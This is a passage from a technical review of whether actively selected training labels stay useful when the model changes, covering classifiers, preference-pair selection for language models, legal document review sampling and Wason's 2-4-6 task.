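| Transfer, without the first 500 labels | 56 of 72 | 11 | 5 |
| Same model, whole curve | 25 of 36 | 9 | 2 |
| Same model, without the first 500 labels | 33 of 36 | 2 | 1 |

Jelenić and colleagues conclude that transfer between such models is generally reasonable, especially with more labels. They use a lenient criterion, counting a transfer as successful unless it is significantly worse than random sampling. If success means doing better than random sampling, the rate is 56% over the whole curve and 78% without the first 500 labels. When the same model selects the labels and trains on them, the rates are 69% and 92%, so changing the model still lowered the success rate.

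The method of choosing examples made a large difference at the start. Over the whole curve, BADGE beat random sampling in 20 of its 24 transfers and was worse in two, while entropy beat random sampling in only 10 and was worse in 11. After the first 500 labels, the two methods were close, with BADGE beating random sampling in 21 transfers and entropy beating it in 19.

Two datasets, Subjectivity and TREC, also appear in the experiment by Lowell and colleagues. On Subjectivity, all 18 transfers between pretrained models beat random sampling, compared with 19 of 32 between Lowell and colleagues' older models. On TREC, transfer improved in both studies as more labels were collected. The pretrained models did significantly worse than random sampling in eight of 18 transfers over the whole learning curve, but in none once the first 500 labels were left out. Lowell and colleagues' models beat random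 sampling in none of 16 transfers with about 480 labels and in 8 of 16 with about 950.

More labels do not always improve transfer. In Lowell and colleagues' results on customer reviews, the number of successful transfers fell from 7 of 16 to 3 of 16 when the labelled set doubled. A poor transfer may therefore not correct itself as labelling continues.

### Image classifiers and general reusability

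A team that expects to replace its model may not know what the replacement will be. Hahn, Huseljic and colleagues (2024), in *General Reusability*, therefore measure how well a set of labels works across many models instead of one pair. For a labelled set L, a random set R of the same size and K different models, general reusability is

GR(L) = (1/K) Σ [perf(m, L) − perf(m, R)],

where perf(m, L) is the accuracy of model m when trained on L, and the sum runs over the K models. If three models change by +2, +1 and −6 percentage points relative to random labels, GR is −1, even though two of the three improved.

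This measure omits the pairwise measure's denominator, so it still works when a model's own choices are poor. It can also include models that never chose any labels. The idea is that labels that suit many existing models will probably suit future ones. The average weights all models equally unless a team assigns other weights, and it can hide a bad result for one of them.

Hahn and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs described earlier. They used residual networks, a common type of image classifier, in three sizes. Each could train in four ways:

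- Standard training used only the labelled images.
- Semi-supervised training also used unlabelled images, with the network's own predictions as provisional labels.
- Self-supervised training first taught the network general features from unlabelled images.
- Combined training used both techniques.

Hahn and colleagues used the networks to choose 3,000 labels by several methods, including BADGE, and averaged the results over three runs. They ranked the resulting label sets by general reusability over all 12 combinations of size and training, and separately by the accuracy of the network used to choose them. They then trained two wider residual networks that had not been used to choose or rank the labels. The table shows the accuracy of the smaller one when trained on the top set from each ranking.

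| Training of the new network | Most reusable set | Random labels | Set with the most accurate selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.05% | 75.95% | 69.77% |
| Self-supervised | 80.09% | 77.30% | 74.23% |
| Semi-supervised | 87.44% | 87.21% | 85.88% |
| Combined | 88.51% | 88.07% | 88.86% |

With standard training, the new network scored more than nine points higher on the most reusable set than on the set that had worked best for the model that chose it. With combined training, the two sets were almost equal, and the new network did slightly better on the other set. The larger new network showed the same pattern, although with combined training it scored 0.2 points lower on the most reusable set than on randomly chosen labels.

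The selectors for these two sets had the same architecture, used BADGE, and differed only in training. The selector for the most reusable set had standard training, and the other had combined training. A selector with combined training has already learned a lot from unlabelled images, so it may select unusual images and skip typical ones. A new network with standard training can learn the typical ones only from the labelled set. This explanation fits the finding that typical examples work better when the budget is small, but Hahn and colleagues did not test it.

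If it is right, moving labels from a weakly trained selector to a strongly trained successor is safer than the reverse. The largest original network, with combined training, reached 91.79% on the most reusable set and 92.78% on the labels it chose itself. The reverse transfer would matter to a team that chooses labels with a powerful model and then trains a smaller one to run on a phone.

The study uses only one dataset, and the new networks are similar to the old ones. General reusability is also hard to use in a live project, because the formula requires a randomly chosen labelled set for comparison and many training runs. It is mainly useful for identifying, on data that already have labels, which selection methods tend to produce reusable sets.

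### Which explanations hold up

Tomanek and Morik did not find consistent support for the most natural explanation, that labels transfer between similar models. They had each pair of models rank the same examples by how useful their labels would be. The correlation between the similarity of the rankings and REU ranged from −0.47 to 0.07 over the five classification datasets, where a positive correlation would have supported the explanation. They also tested whether the successor relied on the same features after training on either set of labels, and those correlations were positive on some datasets and negative on others.

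No single measure of similarity between two models could fully explain how well one learns from labels chosen by the other, because similarity is the same in both directions, while the result of reuse depends on which model chose the labels. On the Nursery data, naive Bayes scored −2.13 with labels chosen by a decision tree, while the tree scored 0.48 with labels chosen by naive Bayes.

Similarity between the two models still seems to matter in extreme cases, such as the nearest-neighbour classifier in the experiments by Hu and colleagues. But two models of the same kind can differ too much for labels chosen by one to work well for the other. Besides the networks that differed only in training, Hahn and colleagues give an example with eight labelled points in two dimensions. The network that chose the points separated the classes almost perfectly. Other networks with slightly different sizes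 and training settings did much worse when trained on the same points, although they did well when they chose their own.

Another possibility is that transfer works when the two models would have chosen similar examples, whatever the models are like. Jelenić and colleagues measure this with acquisition sequence mismatch (ASM), which compares two models' choices round by round:

ASM = (1/T) Σₜ (1/|Bₜ|) min Σᵢ d(aᵢ, bᵢ).

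T is the number of rounds, and |Bₜ| is the number of examples each model chooses in round t. A program pairs each example aᵢ from one model with an example bᵢ from the other in the way that minimizes the total distance. The distance d between two texts is computed from the average of each text's word vectors. Two models that pick different but similar texts therefore get a low mismatch.

Suppose one model chooses texts a₁ and a₂, and the other chooses b₁ and b₂. The distances from a₁ to b₁ and b₂ are 0.1 and 0.6, and those from a₂ are 0.5 and 0.3. Pairing a₁ with b₁ and a₂ with b₂ gives a total of 0.4, and the other pairing gives 1.1. The mismatch for that round is the smaller total divided by the number of pairs, 0.4/2 = 0.2.

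Transfers tended to do better when the mismatch was lower, but the relationship was weak. The rank correlations were −0.11, −0.19, −0.27 and −0.38 on the four datasets. All were statistically significant, but even the strongest accounts for only about 14% of the variation in ranks.

Tomanek and Morik had tested a similar idea by dividing the pool into 20 clusters and comparing how two models spread their choices over them. More similar choices went with better reuse on all five datasets, but they rejected the explanation because the correlations were low, from 0.03 to 0.37. With only 12 transfers per dataset, however, a correlation must reach about 0.58 to be significant at the 5% level, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect. In both studies, similar choices went with slightly better reuse on every dataset.

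The mismatch depended more on the method of choosing examples than on the pair of models. BADGE had the lowest mismatch and core-set the highest. With entropy, different models chose similar final sets but in a different order, which may be why its early transfers were poor and its later ones good. Jelenić and colleagues speculate that entropy samples one part of the boundary at a time, while BADGE samples along the whole boundary in every round.

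Transfer can succeed without a low mismatch. After the first 500 labels, core-set beat random sampling in 16 of 24 transfers despite having the highest mismatch. A team also cannot calculate the mismatch for a successor that does not exist yet, because the calculation requires knowing which examples that model would choose.

Shared representations are a weaker explanation. Lowell and colleagues compared the features each neural network learned from its own choices with those it learned from another model's. For every test text, they ranked all the other test texts by similarity in each feature space, then correlated the rankings. The average rank correlations were at least 0.95, even for pairs with clear differences in accuracy. For the CNN on customer reviews, the correlation between training on its own committee's labels and on the LSTM committee's labels was 0.988. All these networks started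 from the same word vectors, which may account for much of the similarity.

Pretraining may still help labels transfer. On the two datasets used with both groups of models, labels transferred more reliably between the pretrained transformers than between Lowell and colleagues' models. But the transformers resembled one another more closely and were trained on a different number of labels, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of pretraining.

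The type of task is a better-supported explanation of whether labels transfer, at least for named-entity recognition. Two independent studies of that task found that labels usually transferred between several kinds of model. This finding does not extend to every task in which a person labels whole sentences, since Baldridge and Osborne found losses in parse selection.

Two studies also support using BADGE to select labels. It gave the most reliable transfers between pretrained language models, and it had the highest general reusability of the methods Hahn and colleagues compared on images. However, using BADGE does not guarantee good transfer. The most accurate image classifier also chose its set with BADGE, and the new network did six points worse when trained on that set than when trained on random labels.

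## Experiments on choosing preference data for language models

Developers of language models also collect preference pairs, for which an annotator reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better answer. A learner can choose the prompts, the answers or both, so it has more ways to skew the data than a learner that picks texts to classify.

Two common methods learn from such pairs. One trains a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. Training fits the scores so that an annotator prefers answer a to answer b with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). An answer that scores 1 point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores 3 points higher has a 95% chance. Developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly.

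Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. It scores an answer y by its implicit reward, β log(π(y)/π₀(y)), where π(y) is the probability that the model being trained gives to y, π₀(y) is that probability before training, and β is a constant. Training raises the implicit reward of the preferred answer relative to that of the other answer.

*DCRM* (2025) notes that preference pairs can be used to train a base model other than the one that generated their answers, so a team can keep its pairs when it replaces its model. Whether selected pairs would train the new model better than random pairs is a separate question, as it was for classifiers.

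### Choosing comparisons by disagreement

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari players from comparisons between video clips one or two seconds long. Using a form of query by committee, they fitted three reward models, sampled ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed, and sent annotators the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most.

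They also ran ablations (tests that remove one part of a system) and found that this selection did worse than random queries in some tasks. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) says it helped in about three quarters of tasks.

In another ablation, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training. The reward model learned only part of the goal, because the clips covered only the agent's early behaviour. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any. A better selection rule could not have fixed this, because the agent had not yet produced the clips that would have helped.

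Gleave and Irving tried similar selection on human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a 417-million-parameter reward model on 4,096 comparisons, each picked from 16 random candidates. They tested uncertainty sampling and two rules based on an ensemble, and none did significantly better than random sampling.

Gleave and Irving suggest two reasons. Uncertainty sampling favours pairs on which people's answers are nearly random. The ensemble should have avoided this, but its members all started from the same pretrained model and so tended to make the same mistakes. When they replaced the annotators with a model whose probabilities they knew exactly, the rank correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its actual error was at most 0.36.

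More recent results on control tasks are also modest. In *LEMUR* (2026), drawing ten times as many candidate queries as needed and keeping the most uncertain gave a small gain over uniform sampling, but the amount of behaviour shown in each query had a larger effect. In a small test with human labels in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), random queries did slightly better than actively selected ones for individual users, who had 100 queries each, and slightly worse on the pooled set of 600.

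### When the model in training chooses its own pairs

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested active selection with current language models. They used online DPO, in which the model in training writes several answers to each prompt, a judge labels some pairs of them, and the model learns from those pairs before writing more. Three reward models and three versions of GPT-5 served as judges in place of human annotators.

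The selection rule first kept the prompts with the highest entropy, estimated from how improbable the model's own answers were on average. It then took the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward from those prompts. The random baseline drew pairs uniformly from the same kind of candidates.

The four models had between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, and each setting had three runs. The main measure was the win rate, the share of prompts on which the judge preferred the model's answer after DPO to its answer before DPO. Oh and colleagues also tracked average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks to check whether the model lost general ability. The table counts their published averages over all combinations of model and judge.

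| Task | Combinations | Higher win rate with active selection | Accuracy fell over 9 points: random | Accuracy fell over 9 points: active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 12 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Helpfulness | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| General instructions | 9 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 10 | 6 | 3 |

Active selection had a lower win rate than random pairs in all six combinations with a GPT-5 judge. The gap was largest for Qwen3-1.7B on harmlessness, at 66.4% for active selection and 85.1% for random pairs. One cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model took 181 seconds with active selection, about 20 times as long as with random pairs.

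Active selection's best case was Gemma-2B on harmlessness with Beaver, a reward model built for safety. Benchmark accuracy rose by 0.06 points with active selection and fell by 9.55 points with random pairs. But the standard deviation for random pairs was 15.9 points, which three runs would produce if one lost about 28 points and the other two almost nothing. One collapse in three runs, against none with active selection, would be weak evidence for active selection. Active selection also had a collapse on general instructions, where Llama-3.2-3B lost an average of 9.4 points, compared with a gain of 1.1 with random pairs.

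The win rates can also be misleading. After 500 steps of one Gemma-2B run with the Beaver judge, the model gave an empty answer to every sampled prompt, yet its win rate was above 70%. A higher win rate therefore indicates improvement only if benchmark scores don't fall.

Oh and colleagues think random pairs do well because a pretrained model's own answers are already varied and informative. They did not test this explanation directly, and they list their use of a single selection rule and the size of their models as limitations. The experiment also did not test whether a successor model could reuse the pairs, since the same model wrote the answers, chose the pairs and learned from them.

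### When a separate model chooses

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reached a much more favourable result with a different setup. For each prompt, 30 open-weight models from 12 families, with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, each wrote an answer. A selector chose two of the 30 answers, and a large Qwen model labelled the pair. The selector learned from the new labels after every 64 prompts.

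The acquisition model was an ensemble of 20 small networks that took as input the features of a reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B, whose weights stayed fixed. The successor was Tulu 3 8B, a model based on Llama 3.1 that had not yet had preference training. Because the successor was trained on pairs selected with a different model, the comparison with random pairs directly tests reusability.

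For each answer, the ensemble's mean gives a predicted reward and its standard deviation a measure of uncertainty. Adding and subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation gives an upper and a lower bound. Melikidze and colleagues propose two rules that look for a large difference in quality:

- DeltaUCB takes the pair with the largest possible gap, meaning the upper bound of one answer minus the lower bound of the other.
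- Double reverse Thompson sampling (DRTS) draws a random reward for each answer from between its bounds and takes the highest. It then draws again and takes the lowest.

The experiments compared DeltaUCB and DRTS with older rules, including InfoMax, which picks the pair whose outcome is least certain. Suppose answer A has a predicted reward between 1.8 and 2.2, B between 0.5 and 2.5, and C between −1.2 and −0.8. InfoMax picks A and B, because either could be better. DeltaUCB picks B and C, whose rewards could differ by as much as 3.7. DRTS always picks C, and pairs it with A 75% of the time and B 25%.

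The next table gives results on the UltraFeedback prompts, a public set of about 60,000. Double Thompson sampling is an older rule for finding two good answers. DeltaQwen always pairs an answer from a large Qwen model with one from a small Qwen model and treats the large model's answer as the better one, so it needs no learning or labelling. IPO and SimPO are alternatives to DPO. Scores are changes in percentage points from the untrained successor. For the first three methods they are averaged over four benchmarks, and for reward models they are measured on RewardBench 2.

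| Rule | Quality gap in chosen pairs (judge's 1–5 scale) | DPO | IPO | SimPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.96 | +4.6 | +12.3 | +16.6 | +27.8 |
| InfoMax | 0.51 | +1.6 | −26.4 | +1.3 | +29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.27 | +2.3 | +12.8 | +10.3 | +22.4 |
| DeltaQwen | 1.63 | +13.7 | +9.8 | +14.5 | +10.0 |
| DRTS | 2.78 | +12.7 | +15.8 | +18.1 | +31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 2.59 | +12.0 | +12.6 | +17.5 | +33.9 |

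With DPO, the pairs selected by DRTS and DeltaUCB were clearly reusable. They gave better results than random pairs on all four prompt collections that Melikidze and colleagues tried. Much of the gain came from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of judged preferences, but both rules also beat random selection on the average of the other three benchmarks. Models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 of the selected pairs did better than models trained on 60,000 random ones.

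InfoMax is the closest of these rules to the uncertainty sampling in earlier sections, and with DPO it did worse than choosing pairs at random on all four collections. It mostly selected answers from small, older models, because the quality of those answers is erratic and the ensemble's estimates of it were uncertain. With IPO, a model that had solved 75.8% of a set of school maths problems solved almost none after training on InfoMax's pairs.

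Active selection saves labels more than it saves computing. Generating 30 answers per prompt took about 600 GPU-hours for the whole prompt set. Labelling all of them would take another 600, but labelling two per prompt takes about 40, so active selection needs roughly 670 in total, including 32 for the selection loop. Random pairs would need about 80, because only two answers per prompt have to be generated. With 10,000 prompts, active selection would take about 110 GPU-hours, not much more than 60,000 random pairs, and would need one-sixth as many labels, which makes it worthwhile if people do the labelling.

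### Reuse across training methods and models

The advantage of the two new rules depends heavily on the method used to train the successor. DRTS beat random pairs by 8.1 points with DPO, 3.5 with IPO and 1.5 with SimPO. The SimPO difference may be noise, since SimPO results had a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs in a separate check. DeltaUCB beat random pairs by only 0.3 points with IPO. DeltaQwen was the best rule in the table for DPO but did worse than random pairs with every other method, which Melikidze and colleagues attribute to its lack of variety.

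For reward models, the evidence for active selection is weaker than it looks in the table. Five repeat runs averaged +27.7 for DRTS and +28.2 for DeltaUCB, about the same as the single run with random pairs. The headline scores came from selector settings tuned separately for DPO and for reward models, and the repeats may not have used the better settings for reward models. With DPO, the repeats averaged +11.4 for DRTS and +10.1 for DeltaUCB, both more than twice the gain from random pairs.

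Reward models also did better with curated data than with actively selected pairs. On prompts from Skywork, a collection built for training reward models, the original pairs gave +37.7, against +26.2 for DeltaUCB and +25.6 for DRTS. The original pairs did best again when Melikidze and colleagues combined the Skywork and UltraFeedback prompts. But with DPO, both active rules beat the original pairs on every collection.

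*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) also found that the benefit of selected data depended on the training method. It selects pairs from existing preference datasets using a difficulty measure taken from DPO, then trains reward models and DPO models on them. The selected pairs helped both, but they helped DPO more. The paper attributes this to the match between the measure and the training method.

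Some of these differences could come from training settings. Melikidze and colleagues tuned DPO on the original UltraFeedback pairs and used the same settings for every selection rule. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) shows that good DPO settings do not reliably carry over between preference datasets or model sizes. Random pairs gained 4.6 points with DPO and 16.6 with SimPO, so the DPO results may understate how useful those pairs are.

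Evidence about different successor models is more limited. Melikidze and colleagues varied the training method, but every successor started from the same 8-billion-parameter model. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives a theoretical bound on the number of labels needed when the language model is frozen and only a linear reward head is trained. The bound does not cover a successor with different features.

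### What the two papers disagree about

Both papers use uniformly random pairs as the baseline, so that is not the main difference between them. Their results also agree more than their titles suggest. Oh and colleagues found no consistent gain from a rule based partly on uncertainty, and Melikidze and colleagues found that the rule based most purely on uncertainty usually did worse than random pairs.

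Both selection rules end by taking a pair with a large predicted gap, but the predictions come from different sources. In Oh and colleagues' experiment, the gap comes from the implicit reward of the model being trained. DPO scales a pair's effect on the model by 1 − σ(g), where g is the preferred answer's current lead in implicit reward. A pair with no gap has a factor of 0.5. If the gap is 3, the factor is 0.05 when the judge agrees with the model and 0.95 when it disagrees. Pairs with a large implicit gap therefore have very little effect on the model unless it ranks the two answers in the opposite order from the judge.

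Melikidze and colleagues use a separate reward model to estimate the gap in quality between two answers. The successor's implicit rewards all start at zero, so it has not yet learned to separate the answers, however large the estimated gap is. A large gap therefore probably makes the judge's label more reliable without making the pair redundant.

Researchers still disagree about how much the gap itself between preferred and rejected answers matters. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) concludes that the quality of the preferred answer is the main influence on DPO and that the rejected answer matters much less. The results for double Thompson sampling are hard to reconcile with that conclusion. Its preferred answers scored 4.86 on the judge's scale, slightly above DRTS's 4.75, yet its gain was less than a fifth as large. The rejected answers differed far more, scoring 4.58 for double Thompson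 sampling and 1.97 for DRTS.

It is also unclear how much of the gain is due to active learning. With DPO training, DeltaQwen beat both new rules on all four prompt collections, even though it does not measure uncertainty. None of the nine rules in the comparison picks the answers that the original Skywork reward model scores highest and lowest. Including such a rule would show what the ensemble and its updates add.

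The most important difference is probably where the answers come from. Thirty models of very different sizes produce many good and bad answers to pair, while one model's answers to the same prompt are likely to be closer in quality. When Melikidze and colleagues restricted DRTS to answers from the 15 largest models, its gain with DPO fell from 11.2 points to 1.7. With the five largest and five smallest models, the gain was 9.0. The gain therefore needs variety in the pool, but we don't know how the lead over random pairs changes, because they did not run random pairs on these smaller pools. Neither paper runs DeltaUCB on a single model's own answers, which would separate the effect of the selection rule from that of the pool.

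## Observations from live annotation projects

Most of the experiments so far are simulations on data that already have labels. Every label is final, the model stays the same throughout, and the researcher can repeat the run with a different seed set. A live project may have none of these advantages.

### A production trial at Google

Rostamizadeh and Kagy (2019), in *The Practical Challenges of Active Learning*, describe a trial in production at Google. The labels were for a model that splits Thai text into words, which is difficult because Thai writers normally leave no spaces between words. The team built two labelled samples from the same text at the same time. One was random, and for the other, a model ranked the sentences by margin.

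Rostamizadeh and Kagy report that several assumptions behind simulated evaluation largely did not hold, and propose guidelines for each problem. According to the longer version of *The Practical Challenges of Active Learning* (2019), the team switched models partway through, annotators relabelled 40% of the sentences, and single runs gave noisy results.

The switch made the trial partly a test of reuse, because sentences that were hard for the old model became training data for the new one. Lowell and colleagues had found that active learning often loses its advantage in this situation.

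Once annotators have corrected its labels, a random sample is as good as one labelled correctly from the start. In an actively selected sample, however, corrections don't change which sentences the model picked, because it had already ranked them based on what it learned from the original labels.

Noise is a problem because a live project pays for its labels only once. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 1.4 points. An advantage of less than about 2.8 points could then easily be due to chance, and many gains in published simulations are smaller than that.

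The trial is therefore better evidence of what can go wrong in a live project than of how many labels active learning saves. Its design is still worth copying. A random sample labelled alongside the actively selected one gives a fair test of the model trained on the selected data, and it is not biased towards any particular model if the team later switches.

### Why practitioners hesitated

Attenberg and Provost asked in *Inactive Learning?* (2011) why so few practitioners used active learning despite extensive research on it. They pointed to rare classes, classes made up of dissimilar groups, and weak early models. These problems make each other worse. A filter for unsafe web pages, for example, might have to catch gambling sites, drug sales and extremist forums, which share little vocabulary. A model whose only unsafe examples are a few gambling sites has no basis for selecting pages of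 the other two kinds for labeling. The pages it does select then produce uninformative labels, and the next model is hardly better.

Another obstacle is the cost of labeling a random sample for comparison. If a project could reach its target accuracy with either 1,000 chosen labels or 2,000 random ones, it would have to pay for all 3,000 to prove that active learning had saved 1,000. Most teams therefore have to rely on their impressions. Romberg and colleagues asked respondents whether active learning had been as effective as intended in their most recent project, but a respondent without a random sample could not have measured this.

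Attenberg and Provost proposed letting annotators search for examples of rare classes. In *Trade-offs in Sampling and Search for Early-stage Interactive Text Classification*, Levonian, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested this on Amazon customer reviews. They simulated a user who labels ten reviews at a time and stops at 200, and ran each setting 100 times. Five data scientists supplied the search queries, such as "Oscar" to find reviews of films.

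Film and television reviews were the rarest class, making up about 6% of the pool. After 200 labels, random sampling reached an F1 of 0.26 and uncertainty sampling reached 0.67. When the user first searched until they found two examples of the class, these scores rose to 0.34 and 0.72. Searching made little difference for the three more common classes.

Uncertainty sampling thus handled a class of this size fairly well, but many of the classes that worry practitioners are much rarer than 6%. Search is also limited, because it can find a scattered piece of a concept only if the user thinks of words that occur there.

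### Estimating accuracy from chosen labels

The team running a live project also has to decide when its model is good enough. Levonian and colleagues' simulated tool estimates F1 by cross-validation. It trains on some of the labelled reviews, tests on the rest, and repeats this until it has tested on every labelled review. The estimate is reliable only if the labelled reviews resemble the pool.

In recognising book reviews, uncertainty sampling produced the best classifier, with an average F1 of 0.91 after 200 labels, compared with 0.83 for random sampling. But the tool's estimate of that classifier's F1 was more than 0.1 too low, and in a typical run the estimate fell as the user added labels. As the model improves, it gets better at picking out the reviews that are still hard for it, which then make up a growing part of the test. A user who saw the falling estimate might abandon a task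 that was going well.

The bias can also go the other way. For film and television reviews, the estimate under uncertainty sampling was too high in every batch. Levonian and colleagues say the early models may have selected easy reviews far from the eventual decision boundary.

A change in class proportions can have the same effect. Suppose a classifier finds 60% of the film reviews and wrongly flags 2% of other reviews. If film reviews make up 6.45% of the pool, its precision is 67% and its F1 is 0.63. In a labelled set where half the reviews are about films, the same classifier has a precision of 97% and an F1 of 0.74. The user therefore cannot add a fixed correction to the estimate.

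Levonian and colleagues tried picking two of every ten reviews at random and using only those to estimate performance. This reduced the bias but made the estimate less stable. After 200 labels, the random part contains 40 reviews, of which roughly ten would be about books and only two or three about films or television. They also tried correcting the bias with importance weights. The resulting classifiers were no better than those from random sampling, and the performance estimates were worse.

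They advise labeling a random evaluation set first, or leaving evaluation until later, and hiding the running estimate from users if it is likely to be wrong. The study used simulated users and known labels, so it does not show how real annotators would react to a misleading estimate.

A random evaluation set requires a lot of labeling when there are many rare classes. For a class that makes up 0.1% of the documents, finding 50 members takes about 50,000 random labels, and a recall estimate based on those 50 still has a margin of error of up to 14 points. Schütze and colleagues argue that no general, efficient method can identify the classes a model has learned, but they also describe several scenarios in which active learning can succeed.

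### Random checks of rejected documents

Lawyers in the United States face the same problem in court-supervised document review. In civil cases, each side must hand over the documents relevant to the other side's requests, from collections that can contain millions. In a common form of technology-assisted review, a model sends reviewers the documents it scores as most likely to be relevant, learns from their decisions and ranks the rest again. Reviewers stop when few relevant documents are turning up and leave the rest unread.

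This model selects likely positives for labeling instead of uncertain cases, but it can also miss a cluster, because relevant documents that don't resemble those already found get low scores and stay unread.

The usual safeguard is to read a random sample of the rejected documents. Because the sample does not depend on the model's scores, it can include documents that the model rejected with complete confidence. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) defines elusion as the proportion of relevant documents in the unreviewed population.

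A hypothetical case in ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, a blog post for specialists in electronic evidence, shows how the estimate works. Reviewers have read 1 million of 5 million documents and marked 250,000 as relevant. They then read a random 2,000 of the 4 million unread documents and find 40 relevant ones:

- The estimated elusion is 40/2,000 = 2%, so about 0.02 × 4,000,000 = 80,000 relevant documents remain unread.
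- The estimated recall is 250,000/(250,000 + 80,000), or 76%.
- A 95% confidence interval for elusion, calculated with Wilson's formula, runs from about 1.5% to 2.7%. That corresponds to between 59,000 and 108,000 missed documents, and to a recall between 70% and 81%.

Webber (2012) warns in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* that a court that relies on a single recall estimate, without its confidence interval, may accept a seriously incomplete set of documents.

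The same sample is much less informative when relevant documents are rare. Lawyers have often used samples of 2,399, which give a margin of error of 2 percentage points for elusion, or 80,000 documents in a pile of 4 million. Even if the sample contains no relevant documents, the 95% upper limit on elusion is about 0.125%, or 5,000 documents. Missing 5,000 hardly matters if the review has found 250,000 relevant documents, but if it has found only 5,000, its recall could be as low as 50%. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) argues that samples of 385 or even 2,400 may reveal a major failure but cannot guarantee success.

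### Mistakes by the reviewers

The calculation above also assumes that reviewers judged every document correctly. The ACEDS example goes on to test this by taking random samples from the documents they had read:

| | Read and marked relevant | Read and marked irrelevant | Unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Sample | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Relevant on second reading | 450 | 200 | 40 |
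| Estimated relevant documents | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 |

Recall is now 225,000/605,000, or 37%, with a 95% interval of roughly 35% to 40%. The earlier interval of 70% to 81% was far off because it accounted only for random variation in the sample of unread documents.

The numbers are invented, but real reviews show similar gaps. ACEDS cites a 2024 study by Maura Grossman and others in which checking only the unread documents overestimated recall by 16 to 36 percentage points in five instances. In one, the estimate was 91%, but the broader sample gave 55%. ACEDS picked these instances to argue against the narrower check, so they don't measure the typical error.

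Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* discusses a June 2026 study by Robert Keeling and colleagues at the law firm Redgrave. A team of 24 people spent 1,123 hours reviewing 45,004 documents from a public archive on opioid marketing with an active-learning tool. The standard check of the rejected documents put recall at 100%. An expert then read 1,000 documents drawn at random from the whole collection and found 73 relevant ones. The team had caught about 47 of these, a recall of 64%. The 95% interval is wide, about 53% to 74%, because the sample contained so few relevant documents.

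Since the check found nothing in the unread pile, most of the missing documents were probably ones that reviewers had read and wrongly rejected. The model had then learned from those mistakes. This is evidence of bad labels more than of a missed cluster. The study also did not train a comparison model on randomly selected documents.

The expert's own judgements were not perfect either. After seeing a generative AI tool's reasoning, he changed his mind about ten documents he had marked irrelevant. Cameron notes that nobody checked whether the AI had corrected him or merely persuaded him. The AI tool had a recall of 88%, measured against the expert's original judgements. Keeling's *Results Are In* presents the results on the website of Relativity, which sells both tools.

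### What courts require

Courts disagree about how much of the process a party must check. In April 2025, the defendant in a case about insulin prices wanted to leave out documents that had been through quality control. eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute* (2025) reports that the judge was concerned about unreliable recall estimates. According to ACEDS, she ordered a sample from the whole collection.

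A federal court in Washington, D.C., required less in August 2026. Berman (2026), in *A Request for “Three-Strata Validation” Was Denied*, explains that both sides had agreed to sample the documents marked irrelevant at random, but the plaintiffs wanted two further checks. The court refused to order a second reading of the documents marked relevant, because this could reveal only that a party had handed over too much. In the ACEDS example, skipping that check would raise the recall estimate only from 37% to 40%. Skipping the documents that reviewers had read and rejected would distort the estimate far more, so it matters whether the sample of "irrelevant" documents includes them.

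The court also refused to order a new check of documents that the parties had excluded before the review, because they had agreed at the start to sample those. That earlier check is important because the recall rates of successive stages multiply. If search terms keep 50% of the relevant documents and the review finds 70% of those, overall recall is 35%.

In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for a random sample of the training documents that Uber had marked irrelevant. eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample* (2026) reports that the judge said the request "has merit", although he refused to raise the recall target from 75% to 85% eleven days before the deadline. Such a sample could expose labeling mistakes that the model had learned from, but finding a missed cluster would still require reading documents outside the training set.

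Outsiders see few of these results. DLA Piper (2026) interprets a recent ruling involving LinkedIn to mean that a party need not disclose detailed performance figures unless the other side shows a specific deficiency. The published cases therefore come mostly from disputes and are a poor guide to how often an ordinary review misses a large group of documents.

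## Studies of people and language models that question their way to a hidden rule

Document-review tools send reviewers the documents that a model predicts are relevant. Similarly, people who try to work out a rule by asking questions tend to ask about examples they expect to fit it, a habit psychologists have studied since 1960. In these experiments, the learner often has no pool of examples to choose from, and instead makes up an example, asks whether it fits the rule, and uses the answer to decide what to ask next.

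### Wason's task

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule about how three numbers relate. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. To find it, the students proposed other sets of three numbers, wrote down their reasons, and learned after each set whether it fitted. Wason asked them to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident.

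Of the 29 students, six were right the first time they announced a rule, 22 were wrong, and one never announced a rule. Students who were wrong could continue, and in all, 21 students eventually found the rule. The most common first mistake was "numbers increasing by two".

Suppose a student's hypothesis is "rising even numbers". In a positive test, the student asks about a case that fits the hypothesis, and in a negative test, about a case that does not.

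| Numbers proposed | Kind of test | Answer | Effect on "rising even numbers" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 10, 12 | positive | yes | none |
| 4, 20, 38 | positive | yes | none |
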